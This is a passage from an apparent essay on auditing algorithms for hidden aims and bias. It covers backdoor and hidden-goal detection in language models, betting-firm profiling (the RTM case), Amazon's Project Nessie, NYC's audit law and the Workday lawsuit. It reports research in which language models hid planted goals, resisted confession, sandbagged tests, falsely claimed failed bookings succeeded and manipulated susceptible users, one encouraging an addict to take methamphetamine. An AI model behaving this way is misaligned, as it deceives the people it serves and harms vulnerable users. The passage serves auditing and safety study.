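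It flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor (85%) and 7 of 320 without it (2.2%). If 50 of 1,000 models had such a backdoor, it would flag about 43 of them correctly and about 21 others falsely, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. Because the false-alarm rate is based on only seven cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4.5%, which would make between four-fifths and half of the flags correct.

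When the statement described the change of address as intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. It was evidently comparing what the model did with what the owner had declared. An auditor looking for an undisclosed aim needs to make the same comparison.

The method missed all 48 backdoors in models trained with a common technique that takes less compute and adds a small set of new weights. A simple alternative ran each model on six sample tasks and listed the words it had become more likely to write. Using these lists, the same reviewer found 41 of those 48 backdoors and 46 of the original 47. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

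Having a clean model for comparison can make a backdoor much easier to find. In earlier experiments that Bulut describes, a language model examined the weights of pairs of models and picked the one with the backdoor in all 17 pairs, but it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone. This is a good reason to require companies to keep earlier versions of their models, as Kleinberg and colleagues wanted for simpler systems.

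Auditors can also mistake an accurate description of a model for evidence of a fault. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested language models as auditors of networks that make clinical predictions. The language models could do a routine audit by sending queries, without the weights. But they reported random noise and accidents of training as faithfully as the patterns the researchers had planted. Someone would still have to decide which of these findings mattered to patients.

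### Models trained to report their own aims

Another approach is to train a model to answer truthfully when an auditor asks about its aims. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct.

They then gave it longer tasks with a second aim that it had to keep secret. In one, it had to book only American Airlines flights for a group of visitors, even though these flights cost far more. The ordinary GPT-4.1 denied having a secret aim, while the trained version nearly always admitted it and claimed to have one in only 0–1% of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of admissions that are true with the share of secret aims admitted, rose from 0 to 0.98.

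A business might well want its booking assistant to favour an expensive supplier, so this test is closer to real commercial use than most. However, the secret aim was in the model's written instructions, which an auditor with the power to demand documents could read. The result also doesn't show that a model would disclose an aim it acquired in training.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained known behaviours into hundreds of copies of a model, then trained a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to any other model built from the same original. An investigator using it succeeded in 59% of *AuditBench* investigations, against 53% with the next-best tool in the paper's comparison. The paper's scores for the older tools differ from the benchmark's current ones, so the 59% can't be ranked against the 58.0%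 above.

The add-on also produces many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to describe behaviours from its own training when the model has none of them, especially when they attach it to the original model. They tested it on two models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about those models and in 15.8% of its answers about *AuditBench* models, which don't underperform deliberately. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

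*WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved the training of such add-ons by averaging the weights of pairs of models to create extra examples. This raised the share of answers that correctly described the planted behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, but by only 0.36 points for models that had learned from documents and received the stronger training against confession.

### Better investigators and better descriptions

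*AuditBench* predicts that more capable investigators will make better use of the tools. An earlier game, in which auditors had to find the hidden goal of a single model, provides some evidence for this. Three of four human teams succeeded. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one AI investigator succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

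Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. Five independent attempts with a 13% chance each would succeed at least once about half the time. More attempts also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of the five investigators had a false-alarm rate of 2%, and a single accusation were enough, the combined rate would be almost 10%.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave an investigator a new way to read activations in the same game. One copy of the model, V, turns an activation h into a written description. Another copy, R, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average error

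L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

By this measure, a description is good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Unlike activation oracles, the method doesn't need examples where researchers already know the right description.

The target in this game had learned to do whatever it believed would score well with the programs that grade answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because it had been trained on invented documents claiming that these programs favor chocolate. The investigator had to find the underlying reason for such odd habits, not just the habits themselves. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, the investigator succeeded 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

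The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found signs of the hidden motive. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the odd habits but not the motive. Without such earlier work, an auditor examining an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as quotations that aren't in the text the model was reading. An auditor can catch those by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's motive is much harder to catch. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims, but found that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. Researchers have also tried to attach a reliable confidence score to each answer from an activation oracle. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*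 (2026) warns that a wrong answer can still get a high score, and an auditor who trusts the scores would act on the mistake.

### How closely planted aims resemble real ones

None of the 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* is discrimination by race or sex. The closest is a model's favouring of Anthropic's researchers over all other users. Investigators rarely discovered this through conversation alone. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Investigators then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with weaker training against confession. A paired test would have been enough if the investigators had known which groups to compare.

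The planted aim of making users emotionally attached resembles one that a company might really have, because attached customers may spend more time and money. But like the betting company imagined at the start, the company could choose a training target that encourages attachment and not disclose it, without training the model to hide the aim. In that case, the benchmark is harder than a real audit.

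The aims planted in AuditBench may be easier to find than one that a determined supplier has hidden in a model's weights. The researchers point out that they planted each behaviour with short, narrow extra training, which tends to leave traces that tools can detect. They have also published their models and tools, so a dishonest supplier could test its own model with the same tools before selling it.

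An aim that a model acquired by itself would probably be harder to isolate, because it might come from many parts of the training data. Shenoy and colleagues found a related difficulty when a behaviour was already in the model on which they trained their add-on. Only 8–10% of the add-on's answers described the behaviour correctly, compared with 22–26% when they planted it after training the add-on.

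Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did test behaviours that nobody had planted. They briefly train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the tendency should learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't. They measure

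R = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training

One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run computer code when it can't run any. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from a clean one. But the auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

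*AuditBench* also reports a behaviour that the researchers had trained into some models by accident. They searched 11,060 records of early investigations for anything they hadn't planted, and found that some targets would finish an answer and then write the user's reply as well. This happened in about a fifth of the records they sampled, almost always in models with the stronger training against confession. The researchers noticed the behaviour by reading ordinary outputs, but they needed the training data to explain it. A bug in the data for that training had put a user's message where the model's answer should have been, in 11.2% of the examples on average. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

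## Predatory targeting and pricing, and where the evidence of intent was found

*AuditBench* planted a hidden aim in each model, so the aim was known from the start. A court that suspects a betting firm or a shop of exploiting its customers has to infer the aim from the company's documents, the variable it chose for the models to predict, and its records of whom the models selected.

An aim is predatory if it is to make money from a person's vulnerability or ignorance. For example, a company might send free bets to a man because he can't stop gambling. Most advertising is different, because the seller would still profit if every customer were well informed and in control of their decisions. This suggests testing whether a practice would still be profitable without the profit from vulnerable customers.

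### How a revenue target can single out people with a gambling problem

Suppose a betting firm has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom have a gambling problem. Each bonus offer costs the firm £2. After receiving one, a customer with a gambling problem loses an extra £30 on average, and any other customer loses an extra £1. The firm has no record of who has a problem, but it knows who bets after midnight.

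| | Bets after midnight | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a gambling problem | 40 | 10 |
| Other customers | 60 | 890 |
| Average extra loss after an offer | £12.60 | £1.32 |
| Firm's profit per offer | £10.60 | −£0.68 |

The £12.60 is (40 × 30 + 60 × 1) ÷ 100. A model trained only to maximise revenue minus the cost of the offers will learn to send them only to the late-night bettors. That earns the firm £1,060, compared with £450 from sending an offer to everyone. The offers reach 80% of the customers with a gambling problem and 6% of the others. Nobody at the firm asked for this targeting, and the model's data never included the words "gambling problem".

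The profit can be split between the two kinds of customer who receive offers:

customers with a gambling problem: 40 × (£30 − £2) = £1,120

other customers: 60 × (£1 − £2) = −£60

Without the first group, the campaign would lose money, so it fails the test. Deleting the time of day from the inputs might not help, because the model could use something else, such as how quickly customers bet their winnings again. Changing what the model is trained to predict would work better. If the firm assigned no value to losses by people with a gambling problem, no group would be worth a £2 offer. But the firm would first have to find out which of its past customers had a problem.

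To run this test on a real campaign, an auditor would need a log of who received offers, a comparison group that received none, and an independent sign of a gambling problem, such as a later request to be barred from the site. A bad result would show that the firm's profit depends on vulnerable customers. To show a predatory aim, the auditor would also need evidence that someone at the firm wanted this result, or learned of it and continued the campaign.

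### What Sky Betting recorded about one customer

A man identified in the English courts only as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing to him between 2017 and about the start of 2019. He describes himself as a recovering online gambling addict. His lawyer said he lost more than £45,000 with the firm over almost ten years, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He first learned how much the firm had recorded about him by using his legal right to request his data, and the lawsuit then forced the firm to disclose far more.

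The firm kept around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, including their favourite time of day for gambling and whether they were "high value", according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. It used this data to build "propensity models". One predicted whether someone who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, and another whether a bingo player would play side games. Others flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the firm could improve the offers it made them.

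The purpose of these predictions is clear without reading the model's weights, because the target variable was a kind of extra gambling and the marketing team used the scores to choose whom to encourage. This shows that the firm wanted customers to gamble more, as any betting firm does, but not that it wanted addicted customers in particular.

In August 2018 alone, the firm selected RTM for 114 email campaigns, nearly four a day, according to the High Court judgment quoted in Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler*. The models had marked him as a high-value customer. The firm also had a system for stopping marketing to people at high risk of harm, but it never identified RTM as one of them. The judge found that its financial triggers were too high for a man of his modest means to reach, even when he was spending all the money he could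 get.

A made-up example shows how a trigger like that fails. Suppose the firm stops marketing to anyone who loses £3,000 in a month. A customer who earns £20,000 a month and loses £3,500 stops getting offers, while one who earns £1,800 and loses all of it still gets them. An auditor could find this fault by reading the rule, but would need information about customers' incomes to measure how many people it affects.

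According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the firm's own witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk. That is close to an admission that the firm understood the problem in general, but it does not show whether anyone there knew about RTM.

### One court ruled for him and another reversed it

In January 2025 the High Court ruled in RTM's favour on the ground of consent, which UK law requires before a company places cookies on someone's device or sends them direct marketing by email. RTM had clicked through and ticked the boxes without reading the terms. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that he had not given real, subjective consent and that his gambling problem had impaired his freedom to choose. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) notes that the judge limited her decision to the facts of this case and the period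 in question.

The judge called the profiling "parasitic", meaning that it had no purpose apart from collecting the data and delivering the marketing, so it was unlawful if the collection and marketing were. Several headlines quoted the word as if it described a firm exploiting an addict. The court did not have to decide whether the firm meant to exploit anyone.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 21 April 2026, allowing the firm's appeal on all five grounds. It held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. These questions depend on what passed between the company and the customer and on the general structure of their relationship. The customer's state of mind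 is irrelevant, as is whether the company knew he was vulnerable. The court also found that the firm had not had a fair chance to respond to the High Court's test, which the judge had devised and neither side had argued for.

The appeal judges also corrected the account of the data. According to the evidence, the firm built its customer profiles mainly from people's transactions, and nothing showed that it had used cookies to personalise the emails RTM complained of. It did use cookie data for adverts on other companies' sites, but his complaint did not cover those. An auditor who examined only the tracking software on the firm's website would have missed the main source of the profiles.

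The most important passage on intent concerns a concession by Sky Betting's lawyer that a betting company can't rely on its own business interests to justify marketing to a problem gambler if it has "grounds to know" that he is one. The Court of Appeal pointed out that the High Court had not found that Sky Betting had such grounds.

The case has gone back to the High Court, where RTM's claims of unfair processing remain undecided, according to Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026). The appeal judges suggested in passing that using someone's data might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that a condition had overridden the person's will. But RTM's existing complaints of unfairness are about the wording of the firm's privacy notices. He would need the Supreme Court's permission to challenge the ruling on consent, as Mishcon de Reya's *RTM v Bonne Terre*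 explains.

### What the firm should have known

If a later court takes up the suggestion about fairness, comparing the firm's two kinds of model may provide the best evidence. DataIQ's *Sky Betting & Gaming bets on data science to spot problem gamblers* describes a system that predicts problem behaviour from customers' activity. The firm can suppress marketing to the customers it identifies, limit their deposits and call them. The firm said that using the previous day's activity had improved its predictions by 11%, and that these measures might reach about 5% of customers.

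DataIQ also describes an award-winning promotion that gave bonuses to "unlucky" players on Sky Vegas, the firm's casino site. Over two months, the firm compared players who received bonuses with a control group, measuring success by whether they were still active one, seven or fourteen days later. The bonuses considerably reduced the number who left. This account is publicity and was not evidence in RTM's lawsuit, but it shows which outcome the firm cared about. The measure doesn't distinguish players who quit after a run of losses because they are bored from those who are trying to stop gambling, so keeping either counts as a success.

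An auditor with both sets of scores could count the customers the firm marked as likely both to respond to offers and to be at risk, then check what it sent them. If the firm kept sending bonuses to people its own system had flagged, it could hardly deny knowing about the risk. If the system missed at-risk customers, the auditor could test whether a competent one would have caught them by building a better model on the same data.

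English courts have so far been reluctant to infer such knowledge. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a negligence claim by Luke Ashton's family against the operator of Betfair, another betting site. *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports that the decision also narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a customer's disorder.

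This could reward firms for not looking for signs of harm. If courts consider only what a firm actually knew, one that builds a good risk model but acts on it half-heartedly is more exposed to liability than one that builds none. The words "should have known" would reduce that problem, provided that courts are willing to consider what the firm could have learned from its data. Regulators can't always find evidence of intent either. The UK's data regulator reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 for sharing customers' data with advertising companies without consent but, according to Computer Weekly, found no evidence that the firm had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

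### Amazon's Project Nessie

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Part of their complaint, in *FTC v. Amazon.com*, concerns a secret pricing algorithm called Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted which products other online shops would reprice to match Amazon, raised Amazon's prices for those products, and kept them high if the other shops followed.

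Suppose Amazon sells 1,000 units of a product at $20, and each costs it $16, for a profit of $4,000. It raises the price to $22. If rivals follow, it sells 950 units and makes $5,700. If they don't, it sells 600 and makes $3,600. The increase pays on average whenever the chance p that rivals will follow satisfies

5,700p + 3,600(1 − p) > 4,000

which means any p above about 19%. If Amazon can quickly reverse an increase that fails, even lower chances are worth taking. A model that predicts p well therefore tells the company where shoppers will find no cheaper alternative.

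Nessie fits the definition of a predatory aim only loosely, because the alleged scheme showed everyone the same price and did not pick out vulnerable people. It relied on shoppers not knowing how the price was set. A shopper who compared prices would find several shops charging about the same and assume that competition had set the price. The FTC claims that this was an unfair method of competition, so it doesn't have to prove that any individual was exploited.

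The FTC's evidence comes largely from Amazon's internal records. The complaint alleges that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion. In April 2018 alone, it allegedly set the prices of more than eight million items that customers bought for a total of nearly $194 million. The FTC also says Amazon switched Nessie off during its Prime Day sales and the holiday season, when press and public attention was higher, and switched it back on afterwards. Amazon stopped using it in 2019. In 2022, according to the complaint, a senior executive suggested turning to "our old friend Nessie" to raise profits.

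Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised Nessie. The company said the tool was meant to stop its automatic price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it ran for a few years on a subset of products before Amazon scrapped it because it didn't work as intended.

If Amazon is right, the logs should show that Nessie raised prices mostly where matching had pushed them close to cost or below it. If the FTC is right, they should show increases wherever rivals were likely to follow, including on products that already made a healthy profit. An expert with the logs and the product costs could check this without studying how the algorithm worked. The definition of what Nessie predicted would also help, because a tool for preventing losses would need data on Amazon's own costs.

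An outsider could have recorded prices at Amazon and other shops and noticed that some rose together. But shops often follow a large competitor's price, and rising wholesale costs would produce a similar pattern. The FTC had to use its power to demand documents to obtain evidence that Amazon had predicted the other shops' response and profited from it. In 2024 the judge allowed the FTC's claims to go ahead, and the court set the trial for February 2027. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

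### Models that learned to manipulate a susceptible few

In the gambling and retail cases, people chose to predict something closely connected to the alleged harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a target that sounds harmless, users' approval. Companies have a good reason to use it, because thumbs-up clicks cost them nothing to collect.

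The researchers trained small language models, including Llama 3 8B, in four settings: therapy-like conversations, help with bookings, advice on whether to do something, and questions about politics. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. Training made the models more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones and less likely to give answers like the poorly rated ones. Some simulated users would reward harmful behaviour, such as encouragement to act on an addiction.

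The models reliably learned to exploit this. In the booking task, they learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like conversation, a trained model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. The models learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. If manipulation raised a susceptible user's rating by 4 points and lowered anyone else's by 3, for example, training for high ratings would favour manipulating only the susceptible users.

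manipulate everyone: 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.86

manipulate only the susceptible: 0.02 × 4 = +0.08

Training can teach a model to manipulate only the susceptible users, because this slightly improves the average rating and even a small gain can be learned if it is consistent. Training discourages manipulating everyone, which makes the average much worse.

Ordinary checks are likely to miss behaviour like this. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user, since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. The average rating will look excellent. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often failed to reveal the problem in Williams and colleagues' models. Adding safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation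 in others.

The researchers wrote the experiment's susceptible users to reward harmful answers. Real people may be less consistent and harder to recognise, but RTM's case suggests that the basic situation is realistic. The High Court judge accepted that he wanted the firm's marketing and perhaps craved it, so a model trained on his approval would have learned to send him more.

Nobody in this experiment told a model to look for vulnerable people. If a company trained a chatbot in the same way, its design documents would describe a wish to please customers, which could be sincere. An investigator would have to find the harm in the conversations by comparing how the model treated users who showed signs of addiction or distress with how it treated others. Evidence of intent could appear later if employees saw that comparison and the company kept training on user approval anyway.

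### What the network itself could add

If a betting firm's revenue model is a neural network, an auditor could search its activations for a direction that distinguishes between customers who later asked to be barred and others who bet as heavily. Karvonen and Marks neutralised directions of this kind for race in hiring models. If doing the same here led the model to choose fewer of the customers who later asked to be barred for offers, the model had been using signs of a gambling problem. This would bear on what the firm should have known, because its own software distinguished the two groups, but it would not show that any employee had noticed.

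At a betting firm, an auditor could probably establish most of this with less work from the logs, by sorting customers by whether they later asked to be barred and counting the offers they received. Chatbots are harder to audit because the data don't record which users are easily led. A direction that separates susceptible users from others could help an auditor choose which of several million conversations to read. The conversations would then be the evidence, and a judge could read them without trusting the method that found them.

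## New York's audit law and the Workday lawsuit

The man who sued Sky Betting and the agency that sued Amazon could both legally demand each company's records. A rejected job applicant often doesn't know whether the employer used screening software. New York City has tried to fix this by making employers publish audits of their hiring tools. In California, rejected applicants are suing Workday, which supplies such tools to employers, and much of the case has been a fight over data that could show how the tools treat different groups.

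### What New York makes employers publish

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Applicants can ask the employer to assess them some other way, but the employer usually doesn't have to agree.

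The audit must give impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool picks applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it only scores them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*.

The median may be far from the cut-off that an employer really uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and the top half of the scores belongs to 52 men and 48 women. The published figure would be

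impact ratio = (48/100) ÷ (52/100) = 0.92

But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women, the ratio that matters to applicants is

impact ratio = (6/100) ÷ (14/100) = 0.43

The employer could publish the 0.92 and comply with the law.

It could also publish the 0.43 and comply, because Local Law 144 requires only disclosure and sets no minimum. Federal and state discrimination law still applies. The audits don't have to cover age or disability, which are both central to the Workday lawsuit. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means American Indian and Pacific Islander applicants.

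### Whose applicants the figures describe

Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use "test data" instead, which the city defines only as data that doesn't come from real use of the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In at least one case, the "scores" were random numbers from a computer program. Random scores come out much the same for every group regardless of what the tool does, so such an audit provides no information about the tool.

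Missing information is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rate each group might have had:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women (90 of 200), for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 90/250, or 36%, and the ratio 0.72. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the rate would be 140/250, or 56%, and the ratio 1.12.

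In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, though the researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are reasons to distrust a published ratio only slightly above 0.80, but neither shows that the tools discriminate.

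Even without this adjustment, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.80. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because an audit may contain about twenty ratios, some of them for very small groups, and a tool with no bias could easily produce one low ratio by chance. Some of the arithmetic is also doubtful, since 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides by the highest rate.

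### Few audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for audits from 391 employers in the law's first months. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for much longer, found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated assessment.

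These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. City rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each must publish an audit. If it gives the score 30% and one of the other criteria 40%, it needn't publish anything, even though the software is the same. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover them. Outsiders can't check that decision, so they can't tell whether an employer with no published audit broke the law. The researchers call such a case "null compliance".

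Employers whose results look bad also have a reason not to publish. The reports in that study contained 386 impact ratios, and 96% were above 0.80. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may think it safer to ignore the law than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, and a large class action could cost far more. The published audits therefore probably overrepresent good results, and nobody can estimate from them how biased a typical hiring tool is.

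Enforcement depends on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The law gives job seekers no right to sue and gives the department no power to demand a company's internal records. An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the law requires one, so has little basis for complaining.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department received two complaints in that period. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible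 ones, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology company's website. The department had therefore missed even some faults that are visible from outside.

DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits itself, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

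### What the applicants say Workday did

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its hiring software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that the software disproportionately harms Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. They also argue that Mobley's résumé could have revealed his race because it lists Morehouse College. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, that signal did affect language models, but in favour of Morehouse students.

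Competition for jobs, rather than bias, could explain Mobley's 100 rejections in a row. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received over 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. If he was applying for more competitive jobs, with a 2% chance each time, it would be about 13%. Telling bias from competition would require comparing the results of many applicants with similar qualifications.

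The plaintiffs are challenging three tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job advert and an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants. Workday has offered Spotlight and Fetch since it bought HiredScore in 2024, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

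The plaintiffs say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, the tools could learn to favor applicants who resemble current staff, much as a model trained on managers' past choices reproduces their prejudices. Workday disputes this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare applicants' qualifications with those the employer asks for, and that it doesn't train them to use or even identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, it may not answer a claim of disparate impact. The health-care model also excluded race, and it still passed over sicker Black patients.

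The lawsuit originally also alleged intentional discrimination, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claim go ahead. She ruled on intent before the parties had exchanged most of their evidence. Claimants generally must describe facts suggesting intent before a court will let them search a company's files, even though those files are the most likely place to find such facts.

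Workday also argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers hand part of those decisions, including rejecting applicants, to Workday's tools. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state.

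### Why thousands of older applicants could join

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a lawsuit that other people with the same complaint can choose to join. People aged 40 and over could join if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". More than 15,000 have joined.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the plaintiffs must eventually identify a specific practice and prove that it caused a significant disparate impact on older applicants. Judge Lin reasoned that the same evidence could settle these points for all of them, since the main question is whether Workday's system disadvantages people over 40. Differences in applicants' qualifications and in how much attention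 employers pay to the scores don't change that question.

Workday had objected that nobody could have been refused a recommendation because it makes none. Lin replied that a "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match might count as a refusal, but left open whether any rating below "strong" would. Lin later declined to exclude applicants screened by technology that Workday recently acquired, according to Law360.

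The court's order did not decide whether the tools are biased. At this stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, and winning only allowed them to notify others. The assumption that one system treats older people the same way at every employer could also be wrong. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, the racial gap in a single model's decisions depended on how the prompt described the employer. Workday's tools may work quite differently, but an expert would have to test them at several employers before treating them as one practice. New York's pooled audits have the same weakness, because a tool's bias could vary by employer.

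### Why the court let Workday keep its bias tests

Workday had already tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs wanted the data, the code and the results. Their lawyers were slow to pursue this and other evidence. In January 2026, two days before they were due to ask for a class action, Lin issued an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and had not sent any of them a demand for evidence.

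Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who rules on disputes over evidence in the case, held in an order dated 29 May 2026 that attorney–client privilege protected the tests. This privilege lets people keep confidential what they tell their lawyers to get legal advice. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends such lawsuits, describes the arguments in detail.

The plaintiffs argued that the privilege covers communications, not facts, that data scientists had written the code, and that regulations, not lawyers, had dictated how to run the tests. Beeler accepted the distinction between communications and facts but relied on an earlier case about a statistical analysis, *Suboh v. BellSouth*. The raw data there was not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it could reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday had said that its lawyers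 selected the data for the bias tests, that the tests were done for legal advice rather than business, and that it had never submitted them to a regulator.

Suppose a lawyer suspects that a tool marks down people returning from a career break, and asks engineers to test it on 5,000 such applicants. Anyone who saw the list of applicants could guess the lawyer's suspicion, which is a good reason to protect the choice of data. It is a weaker reason to protect the results. If the tool accepted returning mothers half as often as other women, that would be a fact about the product, regardless of who asked for the test.

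The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to give up the privilege. According to Houston Harbaugh, it mattered that Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. On 24 June Lin upheld the ruling, calling it "well-reasoned".

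### Applicants' data and Workday's own staff records

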